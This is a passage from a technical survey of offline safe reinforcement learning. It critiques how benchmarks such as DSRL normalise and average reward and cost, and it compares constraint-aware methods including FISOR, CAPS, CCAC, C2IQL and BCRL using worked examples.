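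*D4RL* (Fu, 2020) criticised earlier offline benchmarks for using only data from partially trained agents, and added data from human demonstrations and hand-designed controllers. DSRL copies D4RL's format, but its trajectories come from agents that were already learning to respect a cost limit, unlike the data in many real problems. A high score on DSRL is therefore weaker evidence of how well a method would do with, for example, recordings of human drivers.

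The developers also thinned out trajectories wherever many had similar total costs and returns. This makes the data more varied, but if outcomes are random, it also changes their apparent probabilities. In the variant of the slow/fast problem where fast has a 1 in 200 chance of costing 200, about 995 of 1,000 fast episodes cost nothing and 5 cost 200. If the filter keeps at most 20 similar episodes, 20 zero-cost episodes and 5 costly ones remain, and the average cost of fast appears to be 40 instead of 1.

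DSRL includes further filters that make the data harder to learn from. One relabels some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, which sharply lowered CPQ's reward and raised its cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Another removes the low-cost trajectories with higher rewards, so the remaining high-reward trajectories all have high costs. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, this usually led to policies with high costs.

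Simulator details also affect whether a method stays within the cost limit. Many methods that do so on Bullet-Safety-Gym's circling tasks exceed the limit on Safety-Gymnasium's, although the tasks are defined almost identically. The DSRL developers suggest that Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps may make learning harder.

### Normalised reward and cost

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so papers usually report

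normalised reward = (J(π) − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = J_c(π) / κ,

where J(π) and J_c(π) are undiscounted averages over the test episodes, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns of any recorded trajectory. Some papers multiply the reward by 100. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, a rule that *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses.

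The formulas vary between papers. DSRL fixes r_min and r_max for each task so that filtering a dataset does not change the scale. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues take them from the dataset. In the GAS paper, Liu and colleagues divide the return by r_max without subtracting r_min. Gronauer divides it by the return of TRPO trained without a cost limit. In the slow/fast problem with a limit of 0.5 and both actions in the data, the same policies receive these scores:

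| Policy | Normalised cost | Reward, minimum subtracted | Reward, divided by maximum | J(π)/J*(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Fast half the time (optimal) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Always fast | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.43 |

The optimal policy scores only 0.5 or 0.7 because r_max is the highest return regardless of safety cost. A safe policy's distance from 1 therefore does not measure how much it could improve. Part of that distance may come from the cost limit and part from luck, since r_max is the return of the best single episode. In the earlier example with random starting positions, even a perfect policy scores only 0.6 when its return is divided by the maximum.

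Scores from different papers are not comparable unless the denominators match. On the car's running task, the best constrained algorithms in Gronauer's tests scored 0.23 while staying within the limit, and CDT scored 0.99 in the DSRL tests. Gronauer's denominator is the return of an agent whose cost was 19 times its limit, whereas DSRL's is the best return in data from agents trained under limits. The cost limits and learning methods may also differ, so the gap doesn't show that CDT is four times as good.

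The cost formula would divide by zero when the limit κ is zero. To avoid this, the CDT paper adds a small constant to κ, and DSRL adds a small constant to both the cost and κ. A policy with zero cost then scores 0 in the CDT paper and 1 in DSRL, and any positive cost gives a score that depends mainly on the constant.

### Safe policies rank first

The CDT paper ranks any safe policy above any unsafe one. It ranks safe policies by highest reward and unsafe policies by lowest cost. Gronauer uses the same rule when at least one of the two policies being compared is safe. This rule prevents a method from winning by ignoring the cost limit. In the DSRL tests on HalfCheetah, the Lagrangian version of BCQ had the highest reward, 1.05, but its cost was 18.21 times the limit. CDT had a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 0.01 times the limit.

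The rule also turns a small difference in measured cost into a large difference in rank, and the measurement is noisy. Suppose an evaluator runs 60 episodes of the slow/fast problem, 20 for each of three seeds. The average cost is within the limit of 0.5 if at most 15 episodes have a cost of 2.

| Probability of choosing fast | True cost as a multiple of the limit | Chance of appearing safe |
|---|---|---|
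| 0.4 | 0.8 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 24% |

The optimal policy fails the test 43% of the time, and when it fails, it ranks below "always slow". A policy that exceeds the limit by 20% passes about one time in four. The test is even less reliable when disasters are rare. In the variant where fast carries a rare cost of 200, 74% of such tests of "always fast" would record no cost.

Turning off a policy's randomness for the test causes a different error. Gronauer does this, but he first reduces the noise towards zero during training, so the policy he tests is close to the one he trained. Doing the same in the slow/fast problem would be a serious mistake, because the optimal policy there has to randomise.

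### What averaging hides

DSRL and the GAS paper both average the normalised cost over three limits. The GAS paper sets its strict limits at 10%, 20% and 30% of the highest cost for the task. If the highest cost is 100, these limits are 10, 20 and 30. A method with costs of 15, 10 and 15 then has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.83. It would count as safe in the results table, although it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%. A method that ignores the requested limit and always has a cost of 15 would also pass, with an average of 0.92. The average reward also includes what a method earned while breaking a limit.

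Averaging the normalised cost over limits also gives strict limits more weight. Exceeding a limit of 20 by 10 units adds 0.5 to the normalised cost, but exceeding a limit of 80 by 10 units adds only 0.125.

Averaging over tasks hides violations in the same way. In the DSRL tests, imitating safe trajectories averaged a cost of 0.75 across the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the limit on four of them, including one of the car's circling tasks, where the cost was 3.38. The accompanying text nevertheless describes this method as staying below the limit on every task.

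Even a score for one task and one limit hides the worst episodes. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one entry for a circling task gives a normalised cost of 0.94 ± 1.53. Costs are never negative, so if 1.53 is a standard deviation, at least one of the averaged results must be more than twice the limit. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a library of safe learning algorithms, shows the distribution of episode costs and discusses the largest violation, but its plots leave out results more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the variant where fast costs 200, a costly episode under the optimal policy is about 20 standard deviations above the mean, so this rule would remove the episodes that matter most.

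The scores can also conflict with a method's goal. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* trains its policy with information about whether each state is safe, but evaluates it by DSRL's average cost so that the results are comparable with earlier ones. A method that aims for safety in every state gets no credit for avoiding the occasional violations that the average permits, but scores lower if it gives up reward to avoid them.

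### Off-policy evaluation

In a simulator, an evaluator can simply run the learned policy. If trial runs are dangerous, the evaluator has to estimate its return and cost from data that other policies produced, which is called off-policy evaluation. One approach, importance sampling, gives each recorded episode a weight equal to how much more likely the new policy was to choose its actions:

w = product over all steps of π(a | s) / π_β(a | s).

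The estimated cost is the average of w · C over the n recorded episodes, where w is an episode's weight and C is its total cost. Replacing C with the episode's return gives the estimated return. If the behaviour policy π_β chose fast 10% of the time and the new policy chooses it 50% of the time, each fast episode has a weight of 5 and each slow one 0.56.

These estimates are correct on average but noisy. With 100 recorded episodes, the standard error of the estimated cost is 0.22, compared with 0.09 for 100 episodes of the new policy itself. The evaluator would need about six times as many recorded episodes to match that precision. In longer episodes, the weights from each step multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the episode's weight is about a million, and a few such episodes determine the estimate.

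The method also requires every action the new policy can take to appear in the data. If all the recorded episodes are slow, each has a weight of 0.5 under the optimal policy. The estimated return is then 2 instead of 7, and the estimated cost is 0 instead of 0.5, so an untested action appears to have no safety cost. The method is also harder to apply to DSRL. The behaviour policy there is a mixture of many policies from training, so its probabilities have to be estimated, and thinning out similar trajectories has changed how often each outcome appears.

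Le and colleagues (2019) used fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's value by repeated regression. This avoids multiplying weights together, but it relies on the network to extrapolate to unrecorded actions. COptiDICE's upper bound on cost is a more cautious estimate because it allows for the possibility that the recorded outcomes were lucky. The DSRL developers say the key challenge for offline methods based on Q-learning is accurately estimating how safe a trained policy is.

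### Tuning by live trials

Offline methods have settings such as the expectile level τ, the temperature η or the strength of a penalty. A researcher who tries several settings in the simulator and keeps the best has used information about cost that the dataset didn't contain. Outside a simulator, those trials would require running policies whose safety is unknown. Using such runs to choose a policy weakens the claim that it learned from fixed data, but running the final policy only to measure its score does not.

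Choosing the best result also favours lucky measurements. Suppose ten settings all produce policies that choose fast with probability 0.6, which exceeds the limit by 20%. If the researcher tests each policy for 60 episodes, the chance that at least one appears safe is 94%. Testing the selected policy on new episodes would correct this bias, but the selection would still have used live trials.

Gronauer openly reports the best safe result from a grid of settings. This is more acceptable for algorithms that learn by interaction, but it still makes the scores optimistic. The CDT paper uses the same settings on all tasks, which leaves less room for tuning to each one. *Beyond Hard Constraints* has a random and a deterministic version of its algorithm, and its main table gives only one for each suite. The random version did better on the Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and the deterministic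 one on MetaDrive. The paper's stated reason is that transitions are random in the first two suites and deterministic in MetaDrive, and an appendix gives both sets of results. Someone with only a dataset would have to choose between the versions without seeing the scores.

Weak baselines can make a new method look better than it is. The DSRL developers say that many earlier implementations of safe algorithms, including Safety Gym's version of CPO, underperformed, and that papers which reused them therefore reported poor results.

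### Testing the predicted maximum

A method that predicts the highest return under a cost limit can produce an inaccurate prediction, a poor policy, or both. The earlier learner that overestimated both rewards found the optimal policy but predicted too high a return. Benchmark scores would not reveal that error, but they would reveal a poor policy that came with an exact dual value.

In a small problem with known transition probabilities, linear programming gives J*(κ) exactly for any limit, so the whole predicted curve can be compared with the true one. Kostrikov and colleagues made a similar comparison without a cost limit, checking implicit Q-learning's values against the optimal values in a small maze. The 10,000 random problems on which Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE are also small enough for an exact comparison. For an offline method, the right comparison may be with the best policy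 near the data. In the first section's example with a cap on shifted probability, a prediction of 5.8 is correct for the method's own target, although it is 1.2 below J*(0.5).

**Upper and lower bounds.** Even when the exact optimum can't be computed, a predicted maximum must lie between a feasible policy's return and the dual bound. With the earlier bounds of 6.4 and 7.5, an evaluator could reject both the dataset frontier's 10 and CPQ's 4 without knowing that the true maximum is 7. Paternain and colleagues measured the gap between dual values and policies' returns on their two-bridge grid. A reliable upper bound needs an exact solver, which is usually unavailable for large robot tasks.

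**Calibration.** A method is well calibrated if the actual results match its predictions or the user's request. The CDT experiment with different requested costs tested this, and it included a simpler model that imitates recorded actions given the state and the cost limit. When the limit was higher than any cost in the data, the simpler model's cost rose sharply on the car's running task, and its reward dropped on the other tasks. Neither happened with CDT. The GAS paper also compares requested with actual cost, for limits from 10% to 90% of the maximum cost.

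Both experiments test whether a policy follows a cost limit, but not whether it earns the most reward possible at that cost. Suppose the slow/fast problem also had a "clumsy" action with a reward of 5 and an expected cost of 1. An agent that chose clumsy with probability κ and slow otherwise would exactly match every requested cost up to 1. At κ = 0.5 it would earn 4.5, although 7 is possible.

An evaluator can also compare the predicted return with the return the policy earns. This catches some overestimates, such as a prediction of 10 when the policy earns 7, but it can miss an underestimate if the policy is poor enough to match the prediction. For example, a learner that predicts 4 and always chooses slow earns the 4 it predicted, but it underestimates the optimum by 3. A requested return is also not always a prediction, since CDT is trained to handle requests that are too high.

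The **regret** of a policy π is J*(κ) − J(π), the return it gives up compared with the optimum. Computing it requires knowing J*(κ), but theorists can bound regret without computing it, as Stradi and colleagues did for agents that learn by interaction. Regret has to be reported with the excess cost, because an unsafe policy can have negative regret. In the slow/fast problem, "always fast" has a regret of 7 − 10 = −3.

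Charging for the excess at the optimal multiplier λ gives a single number,

J*(κ) − J(π) + λ(J_c(π) − κ).

This score is never negative, because J(π) is at most J*(J_c(π)), which is at most J*(κ) + λ(J_c(π) − κ) by the straight-line bound from CMDP theory. But the score alone is not enough to judge a policy. In the slow/fast problem at λ = 6, it is 0 for every policy, including one that is always unsafe and one that gives up 3 units of reward.

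## Value functions for zero cost and for any cost limit, 2024 to 2026

Most of the value-based methods for fixed datasets described so far learn a policy for one positive cost limit. Since 2024, researchers have also worked on two variants. In one, the agent must incur no cost. In the other, the policy or its value functions take the cost limit κ as an input, so the user can change the limit without retraining.

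### Finding the states from which harm is avoidable

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, object that a positive limit on expected cost always permits some violations, and that someone has to choose the limit for each task. Their method, FISOR, requires the agent never to enter an unsafe state. This is impossible from some states. For example, a car already sliding towards a wall may hit it whatever the driver does. FISOR therefore first identifies the feasible states, from which some policy can avoid all future violations.

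An obvious test is whether the lowest achievable expected cost from a state is zero, but this works badly with learned values. Costs are never negative, so a feasible state has a value of exactly 0, and a network rarely outputs exactly 0. An estimate of 0.02 could be a harmless error or a real danger. FISOR instead uses a function h(s) that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. From Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory, it takes the value

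V_h(s) = min over policies of (max over t of h(sₜ)), starting from s.

V_h(s) is the worst violation along the path from state s if the agent steers as well as it can. The state is feasible if V_h(s) is at most 0. States well inside the feasible region have clearly negative values, so a small error does not change their sign.

FISOR learns this value with two regressions modelled on implicit Q-learning. For V_h it minimises

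E[|τ − 1(Q_h(s, a) > V_h(s))| · (Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s))²],

and for Q_h it minimises

E[((1 − γ)h(s) + γ · max(h(s), V_h(s′)) − Q_h(s, a))²].

The first loss is a reversed expectile loss. With τ = 0.9, it gives a weight of 0.1 to actions whose value is above V_h and 0.9 to those whose value is below it, so V_h moves towards the value of the safest recorded action. The maximum in the second loss passes the worst violation back to earlier states, whereas an ordinary Bellman target would add up all the costs.

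The policy imitates recorded actions with weights that depend on the state:

- in a feasible state, exp(α₁A(s, a)) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise;
- in an infeasible state, exp(−α₂A_h(s, a)).

A is the reward advantage, A_h = Q_h − V_h is the advantage for violations, and α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the weights favour the better actions. The agent thus pursues reward inside the feasible region using only actions that keep it there, and if it is outside, it ignores reward and tries to limit the violation. A diffusion model learns the weighted actions. At each step, the agent samples 16 candidates from the model and executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

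Zheng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Replacing V_h with an ordinary cost value made the estimated infeasible region far too large, and the reward on the car's running task fell from 0.73 to −0.33. Giving infeasible states no weight raised the cost above the limit on five of six navigation tasks, because the agent never learned to recover. Replacing the diffusion model with a normal distribution over actions also raised the cost above the limit on five of the six.

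When outcomes are random, the feasibility test can accept an unsafe move, because the regression for Q_h averages over next states while the requirement concerns the worst one. Suppose h is −1 in every safe state, and a move has a one in ten chance of leading to a crash, where h = 1. With γ close to 1, the average is about −0.8, so the test classifies the move as safe.

The reward advantage has a different problem, because FISOR learns it by implicit Q-learning on the whole dataset, without any safety filter. Suppose an agent at a junction can turn right for a guaranteed reward of 5, or left to a place where a dangerous action earns 10 and a safe one earns 1. Both turns are feasible. The reward values are 10 for left and 5 for right, so FISOR favours left, where the safety filter leaves only the action that earns 1. The best return at zero cost, J*(0), is 5. FISOR's reward value therefore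 estimates the best return without a cost limit, and gives little information about J*(0).

### What a zero-cost rule gives up

In the slow/fast problem with a cost limit of 0.5, requiring zero cost lowers the best return from 7 to 4. Tests of FISOR show a similar loss, though it is mixed with other effects.

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks with stricter cost limits than usual, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the rest. FISOR, with one set of hyperparameters, was the only method that stayed within the limit on all 26. On 20 of them, it had the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit. The table gives normalised rewards, with the cost as a multiple of the limit in brackets.

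| Task | FISOR | Best safe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.89 (0.00) | CDT, 0.98 (0.91) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.89 (0.00) | CDT, 0.97 (0.55) |
| Ball, running | 0.18 (0.00) | CDT, 0.32 (0.45) |
| Car, running | 0.73 (0.14) | COptiDICE, 0.92 (0.00) |
| Drone, running | 0.30 (0.55) | CDT, 0.58 (0.30) |
| Car, circling | 0.40 (0.11) | TREBI, 0.49 (0.73) |

On four of these tasks, the competing method used more of the permitted cost than FISOR did. But on the car and drone running tasks, it had both a higher reward and a lower cost, so the zero-cost requirement cannot explain FISOR's lower reward there.

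FISOR also did not achieve zero cost in general. Its average cost rounds to zero on only 7 of the 26 tasks. On one task, in which a car pushes a box, its cost was 0.89 of the limit of 10, or about nine unsafe steps per episode, so it passed the test.

V-OCBF (2025) and the 2026 method with latent feasibility guidance also separate safe states from unsafe ones. FISOR's asymmetric loss favours low values in order to estimate how safe the agent could be if it chooses the safest action later. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents LSPC, which uses an asymmetric loss in the opposite direction, discouraging underestimates of cost to guard against a policy that looks safer than it is.

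### Why one network for all limits is harder

In some applications, nobody knows the cost limit until the system is in use. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that sprays crops, where the reward is the area covered and the cost is the power used. The limit depends on the battery's charge that day.

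Yao and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 for agents that learn by interaction, with a method called constraint-conditioned policy optimisation. Chemingui and colleagues write that the method approximates value functions for limits that did not occur in training and gives the policy the limit as it learns.

With a single limit, a learner needs one policy, one multiplier and one pair of value functions. Changing the limit changes the best policy, which changes the value of actions throughout the episode because those values depend on what the agent does later. The multiplier changes too. In the slow/fast problem, it is 6 for limits between 0 and 1 and 0 for limits above 1. A network that covers every limit κ has to represent all these solutions and interpolate between the limits used in training. Its cost estimates also have to be accurate over a range of values, because the learner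 compares them with many limits instead of one.

Learning from a fixed dataset adds another difficulty, because each recorded step contains a state, an action, a reward and a cost, but usually not the cost limit the agent was trying to meet. CAPS, CCAC, C2IQL and budget-conditioned reachability deal with this in different ways.

### Switching between a careful and an ambitious policy

Chemingui and colleagues' Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching (CAPS) does not use the cost limit during training. It learns two action-value functions, Q for an agent that only maximises reward and Q_c for an agent that only minimises cost. It then extracts several policies from these functions by advantage-weighted regression, with weights exp(β(A − λA_c)) and a different fixed λ for each policy. The first policy optimises only reward and the last only cost.

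The limit enters when the agent acts. At each step, every policy proposes an action. CAPS keeps the proposals for which

cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ

and executes the one with the highest Q. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest Q_c. The test asks whether the agent could still expect to finish within the limit if it took this action and then behaved as carefully as possible.

CAPS uses Q_c to decide which actions are allowed and Q to rank them, but the two are calculated for incompatible futures. Q_c is calculated as if the agent will minimise cost after the action, and Q as if it will ignore cost. At the junction described above with a limit of zero, CAPS would also turn left and end up with a reward of 1. Like FISOR, it can act safely without an estimate of J*(κ).

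Chemingui and colleagues prove that with an exact Q_c, the expected total cost from the start is at most

max(V_c(s), κ) + Tε,

where V_c(s) is the lowest achievable expected cost, T is the number of steps and ε measures luck. It is the largest difference in V_c between two states that can follow the same action. In a deterministic problem ε is 0 and CAPS meets every limit that is achievable.

Chance can push the expected cost of CAPS above the limit. Suppose an episode consists of ten slow/fast choices, with rewards and costs adding up, and the limit on the total cost is 5. The optimum for expected cost is to choose fast five times, for a return of 70. CAPS chooses fast as long as the cost so far plus 1 is at most 5, so it stops only when three bad outcomes have brought the cost to 6, which happens in 95% of episodes. Its expected cost is about 5.87 and its return about 75.2. The expected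 cost exceeds 5 because the agent keeps choosing fast while its total is low but cannot reduce the total once it reaches 6. The theorem does not rule this out, since with ε = 2 its bound on the expected cost is 25, and ten choices can cost at most 20.

On the standard DSRL test, CAPS built on implicit Q-learning was safe on 34 of 38 tasks. A version built on another offline algorithm, soft actor-critic with an imitation penalty, was safe on 30, and CDT was safe on 19. These counts use the cost averaged over three limits. Chemingui and colleagues also counted safe tasks at individual limits:

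| Limit (Safety-Gymnasium / other suites) | CAPS with implicit Q-learning | CAPS with soft actor-critic | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

The standard test averages over the cost limits in the last three rows. Its count of 34 for the first version is higher than the count at any one of those limits, and it does not show ten failures at the strictest limit.

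The main version of CAPS uses two policies, one for reward and one for cost. Using four policies worked slightly better, and using eight added little more. The two policies share most of their network, which raises reward but makes the cost policy worse at keeping cost low. On one task in which a car drives to a goal, the cost policy incurred a cost of about 15 or 20 with the shared network, depending on the algorithm. CAPS relies on this policy when every other proposal fails, so it has no safe fallback on that task when the cost limit is 10. This may be one reason for the low counts in the table's first row.

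Chemingui and colleagues also tried fitted Q evaluation to estimate the actual reward and cost of each policy. When they used it for both, the estimated costs exceeded the limit so often that the agent kept choosing the least costly action and earned little reward. When they used it for reward only, performance was about the same as before. These results fit the earlier argument that errors in cost do more damage than errors in reward.

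### Learning how behaviour depends on the budget

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CCAC), bring the cost limit back into training. CCAC treats each recorded trajectory as if it began with a budget equal to its total cost, then subtracts the cost incurred at each step. This gives every recorded step a budget, so the learner can model which states and actions go with which budgets.

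Two networks do this. A variational autoencoder, the kind of network that CPQ uses to recognise familiar actions, generates state-action pairs for a given budget. A classifier then estimates whether a pair goes over a budget. To train the classifier, the method draws budgets at random and labels a pair from the dataset as over budget if its trajectory cost more than the budget from that point on. Guo and colleagues call over-budget pairs out-of-distribution even when the dataset contains them, which is not the term's usual meaning.

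The cost critic Q_c(s, a | κ) minimises the ordinary Bellman error subject to

E[Q_c(s, a | κ)] ≥ ε over the generated pairs that are over budget,

where ε can be a number above every total cost in the data. This raises the estimated cost of over-budget behaviour, much as CPQ does for unfamiliar actions. The policy then maximises Q(s, a | κ) subject to an average Q_c(s, a | κ) of at most κ, for every budget in the data. Each budget needs its own multiplier, so a network outputs λ as a function of κ.

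Attaching the recorded cost to each step brings back the problem of luck that affects CDT. In the slow/fast problem, the only fast episodes with a budget of 0 are the lucky ones, so the Bellman regression learns that fast has zero cost at that budget. The extra constraint corrects the estimate only if the classifier gives fast a score above 0.5, which marks it as over budget. If fast has a cost of 200 once in 200 episodes, its expected cost is 1, which exceeds a budget of 0.5, but a perfect classifier gives it a score of only 0.005 at that budget.

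Guo and colleagues tested CCAC on nine tasks with running, circling and speed-limited robots, at cost limits of 5 or 10. Their reward scaling is unusual in that a score of 1 is the highest return of any recorded trajectory within the limit, the dataset frontier PF(κ). This makes the scores easier to interpret than DSRL's, but not comparable with them.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
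|---|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1 |
| CDT | 0.90 | 1.84 | 6 |
| TREBI | 0.60 | 3.42 | 7 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.66 | 1.14 | 5 |

CCAC had the highest reward of any safe method on seven tasks, and CDT on the other two. On average CCAC came close to the frontier, and on the ant's circling task it scored 1.01, slightly above the frontier. FISOR earned little more than half as much reward as CCAC for a somewhat lower cost, which again shows how much reward can be lost by requiring zero cost. On the car's running task FISOR had a cost of 2.37 times the limit, whereas Zheng and colleagues had measured 0.14 at the same limit. Its record of being safe on all 26 tasks may therefore depend on details of training or evaluation.

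In a harder test, Guo and colleagues removed every trajectory whose cost was below a threshold, then set the limit at half that threshold. No complete trajectory in the data was safe, so the agent had to assemble safe behaviour from parts of unsafe ones. CCAC averaged a reward of 0.85 and a cost of 0.25, compared with 0.44 and 0.22 for FISOR and 0.91 and 2.41 for CDT. CCAC also adjusted when the budget doubled halfway through an episode, although budgets in the training data only fall. Removing the generator and the classifier raised costs substantially. Guo and colleagues warn that these two components could become a bottleneck when states and actions have many dimensions.

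### Reward and cost of the same policy

CAPS learns Q under one implicit policy and Q_c under another. *C2IQL* (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) starts from Constrained Implicit Q-learning (CIQL), which avoids this mismatch. CIQL extends the expectile update for reward to problems with a cost limit, then estimates the cost value under the same implicit policy as the reward value.

The expectile condition shows what an implicit policy is. The τ-expectile m of the action-values in a state satisfies

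m = E[w(a) · Q(s, a)] / E[w(a)],

where the average is over recorded actions, and w(a) is τ if Q(s, a) is above m and 1 − τ if it is below. The value m is thus the average return of a policy that reweights the recorded actions by w. Nobody trains this policy, but it has a definite cost, which the same weights applied to Q_c will give.

If half of a slow/fast dataset is fast and τ = 0.9, the reward expectile is 9.4, with weights of 0.9 for fast and 0.1 for slow. The same weights give an expected cost of 0.9, and a policy that chooses fast with probability 0.9 achieves both values. If the learner had instead fitted a separate expectile to cost that favours low values, as CAPS does, it would have estimated a cost of 0.1. The highest reward achievable at that cost is 4.6.

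This example evaluates only the ordinary expectile's policy, which exceeds the cost limit of 0.5. A constrained update must also shift the weights towards less costly actions. An expectile uses only two weights, one for actions above m and one for those below, so how the update shifts the weights determines how close the estimate can get to J*(κ).

The second difficulty Liu and colleagues identify, raised in the first section, is that the limit applies to undiscounted cost while the cost values are discounted. The full method, C2IQL, adds a reconstruction model that learns to recover the undiscounted cost from discounted values. It also takes the limit as an input, so it can adapt to different limits.

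Liu and colleagues report higher rewards than the baselines on DSRL while meeting the constraints at several cost limits. They also present the gap between undiscounted limits and discounted values as a finding that matters beyond their own method. It applies equally to the other value-based methods here that learn discounted costs and are then tested on undiscounted ones.

### Charging the budget for expected cost

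*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends reachability from zero cost to any cost limit. Its method, Budget-Conditioned Reachability RL (BCRL), adds a remaining budget δ to the state. It first learns the lowest achievable expected costs, V_c(s) and Q_c(s, a), without using the reward. An action a is permissible in state s with budget δ if Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ, and at least one such action exists if V_c(s) ≤ δ.

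The natural way to update the budget is to subtract what the agent has spent:

δ′ = (δ − c)/γ.

TREBI uses the same rule, and CAPS and CCAC use it without discounting. The rule enforces the limit in a deterministic problem. When outcomes are random, an unlucky transition can leave the agent in a state where even the lowest-cost policy exceeds the remaining budget. Switching to that policy does not guarantee that the average cost stays within the limit, as in the ten-choice example.

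BCRL replaces this rule with what the paper calls soft budget-tracking:

δ′ = V_c(s′) + (δ − Q_c(s, a))/γ.

Two properties follow. Since the agent took a permissible action, δ − Q_c(s, a) is not negative, so δ′ is at least V_c(s′) and the next state also has a permissible action. And because Q_c(s, a) equals c + γE[V_c(s′)], averaging over next states gives

c + γE[δ′] = δ.

The cost just incurred plus the discounted average of the new budget equals the old budget. Applying this rule repeatedly keeps the expected cost from any state at or below its budget. The agent gets a larger budget after bad luck and a smaller one after good luck, which a rule for individual episodes would not allow.

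In the ten-choice episode, ignoring discounting, the costly outcome of fast counts as a state with V_c = 2 and the harmless outcome as a state with V_c = 0. The budget rises by 1 after the costly outcome and falls by 1 after the harmless one. Subtracting the cost of 2 from the budget after the costly outcome means that each fast choice lowers the budget by 1 in either case. The table compares the rules for a limit of 5.

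| Rule | Expected cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy with a limit on expected cost | 5 | 70 |
| Soft budget-tracking | 5 | 70 |
| Subtract actual costs, test the expected cost of the next action | 5.87 | 75.2 |
| Subtract actual costs, never risk exceeding 5 | 3.98 | 63.9 |

The last row shows the every-episode limit from the first section. The agent stops choosing the fast option once its cost reaches 4, because one more bad outcome would break the limit. This guarantee lowers its return by about 6 units, and a limit on expected cost does not require it. With soft tracking, an agent can have five bad outcomes and a total cost of 10, so soft tracking is unsuitable when the limit must hold in every episode.

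Soft tracking is not always optimal. With a single choice and a limit of 0.5, Q_c for fast is 1, so BCRL rules it out and earns 4 instead of the optimal 7. The paper acknowledges that its permissible set may exclude some policies that satisfy the expected-cost limit. A user could recover the loss here by randomly starting half of the episodes with a budget of 0 and half with a budget of 1, for an average cost of 0.5 and an average return of 7. The concavity argument for J*(κ) uses the same kind of mixture, and a policy that accepts any limit needs no retraining for it.

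To train, BCRL gives each recorded transition a random budget between Q_c(s, a) and the largest possible cost, computes δ′, and runs implicit Q-learning on the enlarged states. It discards no data, because every transition is permissible for some budget. The reward value V(s, δ) reflects what the agent will be allowed to do later. At the junction with a zero budget, turning left is worth 1 and turning right 5, so BCRL turns right.

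At the start of an episode, V(s, δ) directly estimates the best return under the limit among policies that follow the budget rule and use supported actions. If the values were exact, this estimate would be a lower bound on J*(κ). Learned values don't guarantee this bound, because underestimating Q_c allows actions whose safety cost is too high, and errors in the reward values can make the estimate too high or too low.

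*Beyond Hard Constraints* includes a comparison with the true optimum, which is rare in this literature. In a grid world with known transition probabilities, linear programming gave both the optimal policy and the best policy under the budget rule. The agent's moves succeeded with a probability between 0.6 and 1. For cost limits of 0.1 and 1, both policies met the limit wherever it was achievable. The policy under the budget rule earned only slightly less reward, and the gap closed as the moves became more reliable. This result supports the budget rule but does not test the accuracy of values that a network learns from data.

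### Results under one protocol

On the standard DSRL test, the same paper ran five methods that accept a cost limit as an input. The table gives average rewards, with average costs in brackets as multiples of the limit.

| Suite | CDT | CAPS | CCAC | LSPC | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.54 (1.06) | 0.36 (0.76) | 0.41 (3.18) | 0.34 (1.10) | 0.38 (0.57) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.68 (1.04) | 0.57 (0.86) | 0.54 (1.07) | 0.60 (1.01) | 0.58 (0.67) |
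| MetaDrive (9) | 0.42 (0.80) | 0.38 (0.54) | −0.06 (0.07) | 0.74 (1.24) | 0.69 (0.81) |

BCRL was safe on all 38 tasks and had the highest reward of any safe method on 16 of them. Its advantage was clearest on MetaDrive, where it earned far more reward than CAPS and CDT. On the other two suites, its average reward was only 0.02 and 0.01 higher than that of CAPS, although its costs were lower. As with CAPS, it may have failed at individual limits on tasks that were counted as safe.

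CCAC does much worse here than in its own tests. Those tests covered only running, circling and speed-limited robots, and CCAC was also safe on several of those tasks in this comparison. It failed in navigation, where its cost reached 3.6 times the limit on one point-robot task, and in driving, where it earned almost no reward. A generator that performs poorly on high-dimensional states could explain this pattern, but the comparison does not test this. LSPC exceeded the cost limit on average in all three suites, so its precaution against underestimating cost was not enough.

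Small differences in such tables deserve little weight. The averages for CAPS nearly match those that Chemingui and colleagues reported, but CDT's average cost on Safety-Gymnasium was 1.66 in their tests and 1.06 in these tests, under nominally the same protocol. That difference is larger than most gaps between methods in the table.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* also tested four of the methods on ship navigation, using about two years of recorded traffic in the Singapore Strait. The agent steered one ship through the most congested 20% of scenarios while the other vessels followed their recorded paths. The agent received a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel.

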